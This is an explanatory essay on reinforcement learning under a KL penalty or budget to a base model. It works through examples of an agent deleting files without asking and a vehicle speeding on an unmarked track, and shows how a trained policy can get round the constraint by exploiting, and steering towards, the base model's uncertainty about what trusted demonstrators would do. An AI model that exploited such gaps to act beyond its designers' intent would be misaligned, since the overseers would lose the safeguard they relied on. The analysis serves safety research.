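# Reinforcement learning from a base model under weak constraints, and the incentive to exploit the base model's uncertainty

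## Training a policy by reward while holding it near a base model

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more probable. A *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) given the text so far, and each token it emits is an action.

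Developers of language models typically begin reinforcement learning with a model that already imitates human behaviour, usually because it has learned to predict human writing. They train it on reward, with an extra term in the objective that discourages it from drifting far from its starting point. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used this method to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles. The extra term is still the most popular way to restrain training on human feedback, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents leave it out.

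This setup involves three policies. The trusted policy, τ, is the behaviour of the demonstrators, for example the people whose writing or actions the model imitates. The base policy or base model, π₀, is the learned predictor of τ. Many papers call it the reference policy. Reinforcement learning turns π₀ into the trained policy, π. Following *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), "trusted" means only that the demonstrators can be relied on to avoid the particular bad outcomes in question. They need not be wise or skilful. Developers know τ only through a finite record of what the demonstrators did, but they can compute the probability that π₀ assigns to any action in any situation, so the training objective uses π₀.

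### Why the reward is a proxy

Training optimises a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that correlates with the designers' real goal in the cases they looked at. This reward never measures exactly what the designers want. If it did, there would be little reason to hold π near the base model.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted summaries that convey a post faithfully to someone who will read nothing else. They regarded ROUGE, an older automatic score that compares a summary with one written by a person, as only a rough proxy for quality. They replaced it with a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of two summaries a human labeller would prefer. The reward model is a better proxy but still imperfect, because the labels may not match what the researchers care about and the network may not predict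 the labels correctly.

Both gaps are real. In the earlier work of Ziegler and colleagues, the trained summarisers became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which took whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred their summaries even to ones written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the summarisers had learned to pass that test. Stiennon and colleagues then trained and monitored their labellers closely, and the labellers came to agree with the researchers on 77% of comparisons. The researchers agreed with one another on 73%, so the reward hardly had a single standard to match. As for the network, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that reward models have adversarial examples, inputs that score well for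 no good reason, and that a language model optimised against a reward model can learn to exploit them.

This need not matter much while π behaves roughly as π₀ does, since the designers checked the proxy on such behaviour. Problems arise under hard optimisation, which leads π to behaviour where the proxy and the goal differ. Cohen and colleagues cite a theoretical result of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell: in a world with limited resources, maximising a function of only some of the things that matter can, in plausible settings, be arbitrarily bad for the rest. A milder, everyday form, in which the proxy keeps rising while true quality falls, is usually called overoptimisation.

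Even with a perfect reward, a language model trained only to maximise it could end up giving the same reply every time. Korbak and colleagues note that a policy which maximises reward and nothing else puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. Ziegler and colleagues used the extra term to preserve variety, to stop π from leaving the range where the reward model is valid, and, in the story task, to keep the text coherent and on topic. Safeguarding against catastrophic behaviour is a considerably more demanding use of the term.

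### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The extra term is nearly always a Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a single choice among actions a, it is

KL(π||π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π₀(a) ).

The KL divergence from π₀ to π is the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for an action to π₀'s, averaged over the actions that π takes. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

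Suppose a software assistant tidying a folder can either ask before deleting anything or delete at once. Under π₀ it asks 99% of the time and deletes at once 1% of the time. Training then moves π to an even split. When π deletes at once, the log ratio is ln(0.5/0.01), or 3.91. When it asks, the log ratio is ln(0.5/0.99), or −0.68. The divergence is the average of these under π, 1.61 nats. It would be ln(1/0.01), or 4.61 nats, if π always deleted at once, and zero if π had not changed.

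The order of the two policies matters. For the even split, KL(π₀||π) is 0.64 nats, less than half of KL(π||π₀). For the policy that always deletes, KL(π₀||π) is infinite, because π gives no probability to an action π₀ often takes. Reinforcement learning puts π first, which is the right order for caution. As Lambert explains, this makes the penalty large where π gives substantial probability to actions that are unlikely under π₀. Training a model to imitate data minimises the divergence in the opposite order.

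Cohen and colleagues give a more intuitive interpretation of KL(π||π₀). If π produces the actions, and an observer who sees only those actions has to judge whether they came from π or π₀, then KL(π||π₀) is the average amount of evidence the observer gets for π.

An *episode* is one complete run of the task, such as a reply or a conversation, and contains many actions. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratios add up, and the whole-episode KL equals the expected sum of the per-token KLs along the text that π writes. Cohen and colleagues state this equality for an agent's entire lifetime, which they treat as a single long episode. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) notes that both calculations must use the same finished texts and matching token probabilities. When an environment responds to the agent's actions, Cohen and colleagues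 count only those actions and take the largest divergence that any sequence of observations could produce.

Although the totals agree, a per-token average can mislead. Ten nats over a 256-token conversation averages 0.04 nats per token, which looks negligible, but π may accumulate nearly all ten on two or three tokens and copy π₀ on the rest. Implementations also differ in how they assign the penalty to tokens. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the resulting training signals. A sequence-level penalty penalizes each token for its own log ratio and those of all later tokens, while a token-level penalty counts only the token's own. A token-level penalty therefore doesn't penalize a token for later divergence that it makes possible.

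### Penalties, budgets and the best policy under a penalty

There are two ways to put KL divergence into the objective. A *KL penalty* subtracts it from the reward, so that training maximises

expected reward − λ · KL(π||π₀),

where the coefficient λ sets the price of a nat in units of reward. (Most papers write β for this coefficient.) A *KL budget* is a hard cap: training maximises expected reward among the policies whose total divergence over the episode is at most b nats.

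The penalty and budget forms are closely related. If a policy is optimal under some penalty and its divergence is b nats, no other policy within b nats can earn more reward, because that policy would have scored higher under the penalty too. The two forms differ when the available reward changes. If training finds a strategy with ten times the reward, a fixed λ permits much more divergence to reach it, while a fixed budget permits no more than before.

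Ziegler and colleagues used a method between these two. They found that runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence, 8 nats in one case, and used a controller to raise the coefficient when the measured divergence was above the target and lower it when it was below. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that later practice returned to a small fixed coefficient, and that many recipes for reasoning models use none.

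The penalised problem has an exact solution. If y stands for a complete output and r(y) for its reward, the best policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/λ ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. So one takes the base model's probability for each output, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and rescales. The proof is short. Call the policy in the formula π*. Some algebra, set out by Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, turns the penalised objective for any policy π into λ · ln Z − λ · KL(π||π*). The first part does not depend on π. The second is a divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the unique optimum.

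Suppose the proxy reward in the assistant example measures speed, giving 1 for deleting at once and 0 for asking. With λ = 1, training raises the probability of deleting at once from 1% to 2.7%. With λ = 0.2 it rises to 60%, and with λ = 0.1 to 99.6%. The smaller the coefficient λ, the more the reward determines the policy's behaviour and the less the base model does. The probability of a behaviour reaches one half roughly where the gain in reward equals λ · ln(1/p), with p the base probability of that behaviour.

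How strictly a given λ constrains the policy therefore depends on the scale of the rewards and on the base model. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the same λ a tenth as strict. For rewards of 0 or 1, Dymetman calculates the λ at which 90% of the policy's outputs would earn a 1. It is about 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it succeeds half the time.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that as λ shrinks towards zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward outputs among those the base model supports. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their relative probabilities under π₀. Real training can produce a worse policy, because the network may be unable to represent the optimum. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, rewarded when the first matches the last, and a policy too simple to take the first symbol into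 account when choosing the last. At a coefficient of 0.1, the optimised policy put 97% of its probability on one of the nine successful sequences.

### What a budget rules out

Let p be the probability of an event under π₀. The event could be producing a particular sentence, or deleting someone's files in any of a million different ways. How many nats does it take to make the event certain?

Suppose an event has probability p under the base model. Among policies that make the event certain, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model excludes every output outside the event and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. This multiplies each remaining output's probability by 1/p, so every log ratio is ln(1/p), and their average, the KL divergence, is ln(1/p) nats. This is the minimum because the chain rule splits the divergence into a part for whether the event happens, which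 is the same for all these policies, and a part for how it happens, which is zero exactly when the policy keeps the base model's proportions. Ten nats are therefore enough for an event with a base probability of 1 in 22,026, since e¹⁰ is about 22,026.

To raise the event to some probability μ short of certainty, the minimum cost is

μ · ln(μ/p) + (1−μ) · ln( (1−μ)/(1−p) ),

a formula that Dymetman derives for rewards of 0 or 1 and that holds for any event. It also gives the most that a budget allows. The right-hand column below is worked out from it for a budget of 10 nats.

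| Base probability of the event | Nats needed to make it certain | Highest probability within 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | certain |
| 1 in 22,026 | 10.0 | certain |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 52% |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 | 39% |

The last rows are possible because a budget limits an average, so a policy can behave exactly like the base model in some episodes and very differently in others. Cohen and colleagues say that this kind of constraint keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. That is fair if the budget is a small fraction of a nat and the outcome is rare enough, but not at 10 nats, one of the budgets in their experiment. With that budget, an outcome that the base model would produce once in a trillion episodes could occur in more than a third of the policy's episodes.

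If an event has probability zero under π₀, any policy that gives it positive probability has infinite divergence from π₀, because the log ratio is infinite there. The event therefore stays impossible under π for any finite divergence budget, regardless of the reward. The same holds for a penalty with any λ above zero.

This made the method attractive as a safeguard. Cohen and colleagues sum up the principle as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do". If π₀ were the trusted policy itself and the demonstrators never took some action, no finite budget would let the trained policy take it. The designers would not have to list the forbidden actions in advance or notice every flaw in the proxy reward. Even with a mediocre reward, training could improve on the demonstrators only by choosing better among actions they might take.

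In practice, π₀ is a prediction of τ made from a limited record, and a language model's predicted probabilities practically never reach zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* observes that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small but still nonzero. An action that the demonstrators would never take therefore has a finite penalty in nats under π₀, which depends on how confidently the base model has ruled it out. This raises the question of whether the guarantee still holds when π₀ is only a learned approximation of τ.

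## Why closeness to an imitator is not closeness to the one imitated

When π₀ is a learned approximation of the trusted policy τ, three divergences matter. Training a model to imitate makes KL(τ||π₀) small. The penalty or budget makes KL(π||π₀) small. Safety depends on KL(π||τ), which becomes infinite when the trained policy π does something the demonstrators would never do. Developers cannot compute KL(π||τ), so they have to hope that keeping the other two small also keeps it small.

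Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality. If two towns are each within 10 km of a third, for example, they are at most 20 km from each other. KL divergence does not obey this inequality. In their Proposition 1, Cohen and colleagues show that KL(π||τ) can be infinite even when KL(τ||π₀) and KL(π||π₀) are both arbitrarily small.

The proof uses a single choice, whether to act or not. The trusted policy τ never acts, while the base policy π₀ and the trained policy π both act with probability ε/2, where ε is a small upper limit on KL(π||π₀) and KL(τ||π₀). If ε = 0.1, π₀ and π both act 5% of the time. KL(π||π₀) is zero because the two policies are identical. Since τ never acts, KL(τ||π₀) has only one term, ln(1/0.95), or about 0.051 nats, which is within the limit of 0.1. But KL(π||τ) is infinite, because π acts 5% of the time and the log ratio in those cases, ln(0.05/0), is infinite.

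This example involves no reward. The trained policy is the imitator itself, which is already infinitely far from the demonstrator in the direction that matters for safety.

Even a minute probability of an excluded action makes the divergence infinite, so a version with finite numbers is more informative. Return to the software assistant, whose probability of deleting files at once rose from 1% under π₀ to 50% under π, at a cost of 1.61 nats. Suppose the demonstrators delete at once one time in a billion. Then KL(τ||π₀) is only 0.01 nats, but KL(π||τ) is 9.67 nats. The gap between KL(π||π₀) and KL(π||τ) follows from an identity that holds for any three policies:

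KL(π||τ) = KL(π||π₀) + Σ π(a) · ln( π₀(a) / τ(a) ).

The last term measures how far the base model overrates each action, averaged over the actions that π takes. Here it is 8.05 nats. Imitation training also compares π₀ with τ, but it averages over the actions of the demonstrators, who almost never delete at once.

### What imitation training penalises

A model learns to imitate by minimising its *cross-entropy loss*. The loss for each of the demonstrator's recorded actions is −ln π₀(action), which is large when the model gave that action a low probability. Averaged over the demonstrators' behaviour, this loss equals KL(τ||π₀) plus a term that does not depend on π₀.

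This loss penalizes ruling out an action that the demonstrators take far more than allowing one that they never take. If π₀ gives 1% to an action that they never take, the loss rises by only about 0.01 nats, because the actions they do take get less probability. If π₀ gives zero to an action that they take even once, the loss is infinite. *On Learning Markov Chains* (2018) describes how this affects an estimator that copies observed frequencies. When a symbol is so rare that it probably won't appear in the sample, the estimator will probably give it zero, which makes the divergence infinite. The usual fix is to add a constant to every count so that no probability is zero.

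A good imitator should therefore assign some probability to actions it has never seen. Cohen and colleagues say that a small KL(τ||π₀) is typically all we can expect from imitation.

### How much protection a record of refusals gives

In the simplest case, an imitator has watched the demonstrator n times in situations where an action X was possible, and the demonstrator never did X. What probability should the imitator give to X next time?

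Laplace's answer assumes that the demonstrator does X with some fixed unknown probability θ, and that every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before any observation. After n cases without X, the weight on each θ is proportional to (1−θ)ⁿ, and the weighted average of θ is 1/(n+2). Hutter (2007) recalls in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that Laplace, taking the sun to have risen on 1,826,213 days, used this rule to put the chance that it would fail to rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

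Under a KL constraint to this imitator, a policy that does X for certain on one occasion uses ln(n+2) nats of the allowed divergence. The last column of the table gives the corresponding amount for a more trusting imitator.

| Cases without X | Laplace's probability of X | Nats to do X once | Nats if "never does X" starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,002 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
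| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,002 | 13.8 | 27.6 |

The protection grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many observations add 2.3 nats. A budget of 10 nats allows one X until the record holds about 22,000 cases, and a budget of 20 nats allows one until it holds about 485 million.

Laplace's assumption arguably overstates the chance of an exception. It spreads the initial weight over a continuum of values, so the exact value θ = 0 gets none, and no amount of evidence can then raise it. In Hutter's example, after any number of black ravens, the rule still gives probability zero to the hypothesis that all ravens are black. Hutter fixes this by putting half of the initial weight on that hypothesis. The probability of an exception then falls to 1/(n+2)², which doubles the penalty in nats. Starting with 99.9% on "never does X" instead of 50% adds at most another 6.9 nats. Even with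 both changes, the penalty grows only logarithmically with n.

Hutter also considers Solomonoff's predictor, which is far more powerful. It averages over all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with short programs. After n identical observations, the probability it gives to an exception is roughly 2 to the power −K(n), where K(n) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs n. K(n) is at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log n, so the penalty for an exception can exceed Laplace's only by a constant and a very slowly growing term. The penalty can also be much lower when n is a large number with a short description. For example, Hutter notes that the predictor gives doom a higher probability on day 2²⁰ than on a comparable random day.

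Neural networks can learn this kind of smoothing when it is optimal. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the last few. Each sequence followed its own randomly drawn rule, so a network had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. A single layer of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer used in most language models, closely matched Laplace's rule. A two-layer transformer matched it less closely, and a one-layer transformer failed. The experiment shows that ordinary cross-entropy training can produce an imitator of the kind described here, but the data came from a process for which Laplace's rule is optimal, so we cannot infer from it how much probability a large language model leaves on unseen actions.

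### Two kinds of uncertainty behind the same number

The probability that π₀ gives to an action can reflect both *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from real variation in what the demonstrator does, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing what the demonstrator would do. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) explains the difference with a coin someone has just handed you. Even if you knew the coin was fair, you could not predict the next flip, and more flips would not help. If you also don't know whether the coin is fair, more flips reduce that part of your uncertainty.

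The distinction is crucial for a safety constraint because aleatoric uncertainty about X means the trusted demonstrator sometimes does X, so X is presumably tolerable. But the base model can have epistemic uncertainty about X even if the demonstrator would never do it.

Consider three situations in which the assistant's base model gives 50% to deleting at once:

- The demonstrator really varies. In thousands of similar cases, she deleted at once half the time and asked half the time.
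- The demonstrator has a fixed habit that the imitator doesn't know. She either always deletes at once or always asks, and the record so far fits both equally well.
- The situation has no precedent. The files sit on a new kind of shared drive, and no demonstrator has ever used one. Laplace's rule with n = 0 gives one half.

The first two situations match a pair of coins in *The Neural Testbed* (2021), one known to be fair and the other known to land the same way every time, though which way is unknown. π₀ outputs the same probabilities in all three situations, so the KL term cannot distinguish them, and a policy that deletes at once incurs a KL penalty of ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, in each. The true divergence from the demonstrator is also about 0.7 nats in the first situation. In the second, it is zero if she always deletes and infinite if she always asks, and in the third it is unknown.

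*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) shows how to recover this information from *joint predictions*, which cover several outcomes together. In its example, a network gives 50% each to "rabbit" and "duck" as the label a random person would choose for a drawing. If people disagree about the drawing, learning one person's label leaves the prediction for the next person's at 50%, but if everyone would agree and the network only lacks data, the first label determines the second.

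This matters for a KL budget over a whole episode, because a language model conditions on all the earlier text, including the trained policy's actions. The formal imitator that Cohen and colleagues study also conditions on the entire history. So the amount of the KL budget used by *repeating* an action does differ between the three cases. The third row below uses Laplace's rule, which gives ten deletions in a row a probability of 1/11.

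| Source of the 50% | Nats to delete at once, one time | Nats to delete at once, ten times running |
|---|---|---|
| Real variation | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| Fixed but unknown habit | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| No precedent | 0.7 | 2.4 |

The constraint is weakest where the base model is most uncertain about the demonstrator, which is where a designer would want it to be strongest. Suppose the trained policy deletes some files. If the base model is uncertain whether the demonstrator habitually deletes files, it updates as if she had deleted them and assigns a higher probability to further deletions, so the constraint does less to prevent them.

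In situations without precedent, an imitator also has to rely on evidence from other situations. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes the best predictor for sequences whose long contexts resemble their shorter endings. When the full context is too rare for a reliable estimate, the predictor falls back on a shorter, more common one. By analogy, an assistant that has never seen the shared drive might predict from what people do with ordinary folders, where deleting immediately is often harmless.

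### Could a better model generalise the refusals?

Laplace's rule predicts X from counts alone, without using what X means. A large language model is trained on a lot of text about why people don't delete each other's files, so it may well predict that a careful person would refuse on the new drive too. On this view, the problem is a weak imitator, and better models will solve it.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes a strong case for part of this view. Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human and easy to tell from one. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well, and so will probably not gain such control. Cohen and Hutter also wrote the paper containing Proposition 1, with two others, and the two papers are consistent because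 this argument is about an imitator that acts on its own predictions. If the imitator gives a disastrous action one chance in a million, it will almost never take that action. But a policy trained on reward and constrained to stay close to the same imitator can take the action with certainty at a KL divergence of 13.8 nats.

Optimism about imitation has good theoretical support. Hutter gives a bound for a Bayesian imitator, one that averages all its hypotheses about the demonstrator by their posterior probability. If the true description of the demonstrator has prior weight w, then KL(τ||π₀), summed over an unlimited future, is at most ln(1/w). A prior weight of one in a billion would limit the total to 20.7 nats. However, the bound averages over the histories that the demonstrator would produce, and it does not cover other histories that a trained policy can bring about. Hutter also warns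 that, after a fixed number of observations, such total bounds give no guarantee about the next one.

The reply also assumes that π₀ is confident enough in the refusal, and how confident it must be depends on the constraint. Suppose designers want an outcome to occur in at most 1% of the trained policy's episodes, whatever the reward. With a budget of 0.1 nats, π₀ must give the outcome a probability of at most about 1 in 6 million. A very good model might be that confident. With a budget of 10 nats, the required probability is about 10⁻⁴³⁷, because the budget limits only an average over episodes. It is hard to see how a model could justify such certainty about a situation nobody has been in.

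Finally, the reply assumes that the model extends the refusal correctly, which the record cannot establish. If no shared drive has come up, "she never deletes without asking" and "she never deletes without asking, except on shared drives" fit every observation equally well, and more data of the same kind won't change their relative weights. Any preference for the first description has to come from the model's prior. A sensible prior does favour it, but an open-minded one keeps some weight on the second. Cohen and colleagues write that an imitator in a novel setting "must be humble about its predictions", and their main theorem quantifies the penalty for exploiting that humility. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning (2021)* studies an imitator that can query the demonstrator instead of guessing.

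A discussion of Cohen and colleagues on the forum LessWrong bears on how often this would matter in practice. One commenter argued that where designers can extrapolate from past rewards to future ones, they can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too, so imitation need not be the weaker guide, though normal behaviour is not necessarily safe. Another replied that reward can be extrapolated further than behaviour, because one can sensibly reward a system for winning at chess or curing malaria even if the intermediate steps are nothing a person would do. The second commenter seems right about tasks of that kind, which are also the ones where developers have most to gain from training beyond imitation. In those tasks, the reward can still differ sharply between actions when the base model has no more relevant examples to draw on.

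## How a weak constraint rewards moving to situations where the base model is uncertain

In the examples so far, the agent met an unfamiliar situation by chance, because the files were on a new kind of drive. But an agent that acts over many steps also influences which situations it meets next. When λ is small, it can get more reward by moving to situations where the base model is uncertain about the demonstrator. This follows from the exact solution of the penalised problem.

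### What a situation is worth under a KL penalty

By Dymetman's rearrangement, the best policy under a penalty scores λ · ln Z. The constant Z is just the average of exp(r/λ) over the outputs that the base model would produce. The best achievable value of a situation is therefore

V = λ · ln E[ exp(r/λ) ],

with the expectation taken under π₀. V is what remains of the reward after the KL charge.

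In the software assistant example, let the reward be 1 for deleting at once and 0 for asking, with λ = 0.2. Where π₀ deletes at once 1% of the time, V is 0.18: the trained policy's average reward is 0.60, minus a penalty of 0.42 for diverging from π₀ by 2.1 nats. On the unfamiliar shared drive, where π₀ deletes at once 50% of the time, V is 0.86. Deleting at once earns the same reward in both places, but the penalty for making it likely is much smaller on the shared drive.

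When λ is large, V is close to the average reward that π₀ would earn. As λ shrinks, V approaches the highest reward that π₀ has any chance of earning. Either way, V depends only on the rewards that π₀ would earn, so developers can estimate it without training anything. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does this for mathematics problems by sampling several answers from π₀ and averaging the exponentials of their rewards. But the estimate can miss rare behaviour. If π₀ deletes immediately 1% of the time, 50 samples will contain no immediate deletion about 60% of the time, and the estimated value will then be zero.

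*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for any point in a text. The best policy picks each next action with probability proportional to π₀(action) · exp(V/λ), where V is any immediate reward plus the value of the situation the action leads to. An action can therefore become more probable because of where it leads, even if it earns no immediate reward.

Only uncertainty about the agent's own actions, meaning uncertainty about what the demonstrator would do, raises the value of a situation. The equations that Zhou and colleagues use take an exponential average over the agent's actions and a plain average over whatever the environment does next. Let λ = 0.1. If a fair coin in the environment decides whether the agent gets 1 or 0, the situation is worth 0.5. If the agent instead chooses between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 0, and π₀ gives each of them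 50%, the situation is worth 0.93, because training can move the policy to the better action.

### The bonus for spread

A Gaussian (bell-shaped) base policy makes the size of this effect easy to calculate. Suppose the action is a number a, that π₀ predicts it with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the reward is g · a. The average of exp(ga/λ) under a Gaussian is exp( gμ/λ + g²σ²/(2λ²) ). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by λ gives

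V = gμ + g²σ²/(2λ).

The first term is the average reward the base model would earn. The second is a bonus for the spread of its predictions, and it grows as λ shrinks. This result is derived from the standard value formula, without an experiment.

The bonus arises because the best policy keeps the base model's variance and raises the mean by gσ²/λ. This shift raises the expected reward by g²σ²/λ, and the KL penalty cancels half of that gain, leaving a bonus of g²σ²/(2λ).

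For a concrete case, imagine a delivery vehicle with a proxy reward for speed, in units of 10 km/h, so that g = 1. On ordinary roads π₀ has seen plenty of drivers and predicts their speed with σ = 0.1, or 1 km/h. No driver in the record ever used a certain unmarked track, and there σ = 1, or 10 km/h. To isolate the effect of spread, let the predicted mean be the same on both. (The numbers are for ease of arithmetic.)

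| λ | σ | Increase in mean speed | KL used (nats) | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 (road) | 0.1 km/h | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 (track) | 10 km/h | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 (road) | 1 km/h | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 (track) | 100 km/h | 50 | 5 |

With the weaker penalty, the trained policy drives 1 km/h faster than the base model on the road and 100 km/h faster on the track. The track speed is ten standard deviations above the mean, where a Gaussian is unreliable, and a base model with fatter tails would allow an even larger increase.

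So far the vehicle has only exploited uncertainty that it happened to encounter. Suppose it now reaches a junction where the base model turns onto the track 1% of the time. Taking the track is worth 0.495 more than staying on the road when λ = 1, and 4.95 more when λ = 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of turning by exp(difference / λ). At λ = 1, this raises the probability of turning from 1% to 1.6%. At λ = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by about 3 × 10²¹, so the vehicle practically always turns. At this λ, the penalty for turning is 4.6 nats, or 0.46 units of reward, and the gain is 4.95. The vehicle would benefit from turning even if the base model drove 40 km/h slower on the track than on the road.

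Under a weak penalty, an agent gains by steering into uncertain situations as well as by exploiting those it meets. Steering is also more sensitive to λ than the bonus is, because halving λ doubles the bonus but quadruples the change in the log-odds of moving to an uncertain situation.

A hard budget weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. If the budget allows b nats for a single choice of speed, the vehicle can raise its mean speed by at most σ · √(2b). With 10 nats that is about 4.5 standard deviations, or 4.5 km/h on the road and 45 km/h on the track. The gain is proportional to σ rather than σ², but it is still ten times larger on the track, where the base model is ten times less certain.

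### The same formula in research on exploration

O'Donoghue (2018) explains in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* that the value formula, λ · ln E[exp(X/λ)], gives the guaranteed payoff that a certain kind of risk-seeking agent would accept in place of an uncertain payoff X. This value is never less than the average of X. O'Donoghue uses the formula deliberately, because an agent that values uncertain outcomes above their average will try parts of its environment that it has not visited, and so learn faster. O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, gives the Gaussian version, with the same bonus of σ²/(2λ) when g is 1, and describes the effect as one that "converts uncertainty into value". The bonus also raises the value of earlier situations from which the agent can reach the uncertain one.

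O'Donoghue's agent is uncertain about rewards and about how its environment works, so it learns something from each visit and the bonus fades. Under a KL penalty, the uncertainty is about what the demonstrator would do. The trained policy can drive along the unmarked track a million times without producing any evidence about how a careful human would drive there, so the bonus stays the same size throughout training as long as developers keep π₀ fixed.

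Part of this preference would remain even if the base model π₀ predicted the demonstrators' behaviour perfectly. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022) describes an agent that can reach its destination by one path if it goes up and by 99 equally good paths if it goes down. An agent that maximises reward alone is indifferent, but Rahme's method goes down 99 times as often, which makes its behaviour more varied and more robust. That method counts all paths equally, whereas a KL penalty weights each path by its probability under π₀. An agent under the penalty therefore favours places where π₀ gives a lot of probability to well-rewarded continuations. This is harmless if the demonstrators really do take all those paths, but π₀ also spreads its probability when it is uncertain which path they would take, and the penalty then favours those places just as strongly.

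### Where the derivation fails

The Gaussian example lets reward grow without limit, which is unrealistic. Many rewards have a maximum, and Cohen and colleagues assume in their formal work that utility lies between 0 and 1. No situation can then be worth more than 1, however uncertain the base model is.

Two situations in which the base model would earn 0.5 on average illustrate what remains of the incentive. In the first, π₀ is confident and gives 98% probability to an action that earns 0.5 and 1% each to actions that earn 0 and 1. In the second, it gives 50% each to the actions that earn 0 and 1.

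| λ | Value where π₀ is confident | Value where π₀ is uncertain | Factor by which training multiplies the odds of choosing the uncertain situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 50 |

The difference in value peaks at moderate λ and then shrinks, because a very weak penalty lets the agent take the best action in either situation. The agent's preference between the situations doesn't shrink, though. The factor in the last column levels off at 50, the ratio of the probabilities (50% and 1%) that π₀ gives to the best action in the two situations. With bounded rewards, then, weakening the penalty no longer makes the pull towards uncertainty grow without limit, but a substantial pull remains. When the penalty is that weak, the larger danger is that the trained policy takes the highest-reward action in every situation.

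The incentive to move to an uncertain situation has no effect if the agent can't influence whether it gets there, for example if the environment alone decides which road the vehicle takes. If the agent has a choice and π₀ gives the relevant action probability q, moving is worthwhile only when the gain in value exceeds roughly λ · ln(1/q). A low q can therefore keep the agent out of a situation even if the base model's predictions there are completely uncertain. This threshold shrinks in proportion to λ, so a weaker constraint gives less protection, and it gives none if the situation arises without any action by the agent.

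Finally, V is the value of the best policy, which training may not find. Zhou and colleagues tested this with puzzles in which d paths lead out from a central node and a language model must write the path to a given goal. Training on next-token prediction had taught the model the shortcut of picking a first step at random and following that path to the end, so it was right only one time in d. REINFORCE and RPO, two algorithms that adjust the model's weights, never did better than that. Q♯, which learns the values in the formula above and uses them to guide an unchanged base model, reached near-perfect accuracy.

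This result is only weak evidence against the incentive. The base model gave the correct first step a probability of 1/d, so the better policy was well within reach, but the algorithms failed to find it. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) cites earlier work in which language-model agents typically failed to explore beyond solutions their pre-trained models already produced. Weak exploration can keep an agent from discovering that situations where the base model is uncertain lead to higher reward, but developers are trying hard to improve exploration for unrelated reasons.

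### Base models that are overconfident instead

The argument assumes that π₀ spreads its predictions in unfamiliar situations, as a good imitator should, but neural networks do not always do this. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes problems caused by base policies that were too confident in such situations. These policies were networks that output the mean and variance of a Gaussian over a simulated robot's movements. The researchers fitted them to expert demonstrations by maximum likelihood, which is the cross-entropy training described earlier. The predicted variance was appropriately small near the demonstrations, but it fell almost to zero further away, where it should have grown. Maximum likelihood rewards a network only for fitting the recorded situations, and nothing in the objective makes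 it uncertain elsewhere.

When the base policy's variance collapses, the KL penalty becomes very large. For two Gaussians with means μ and μ₀, the divergence contains the term (μ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²), where σ₀² is the base policy's variance. If the means differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. The gradient also grows in proportion to 1/σ₀². The penalty then pulls the trained policy towards the base model's mean prediction most strongly where that prediction is a poor guess.

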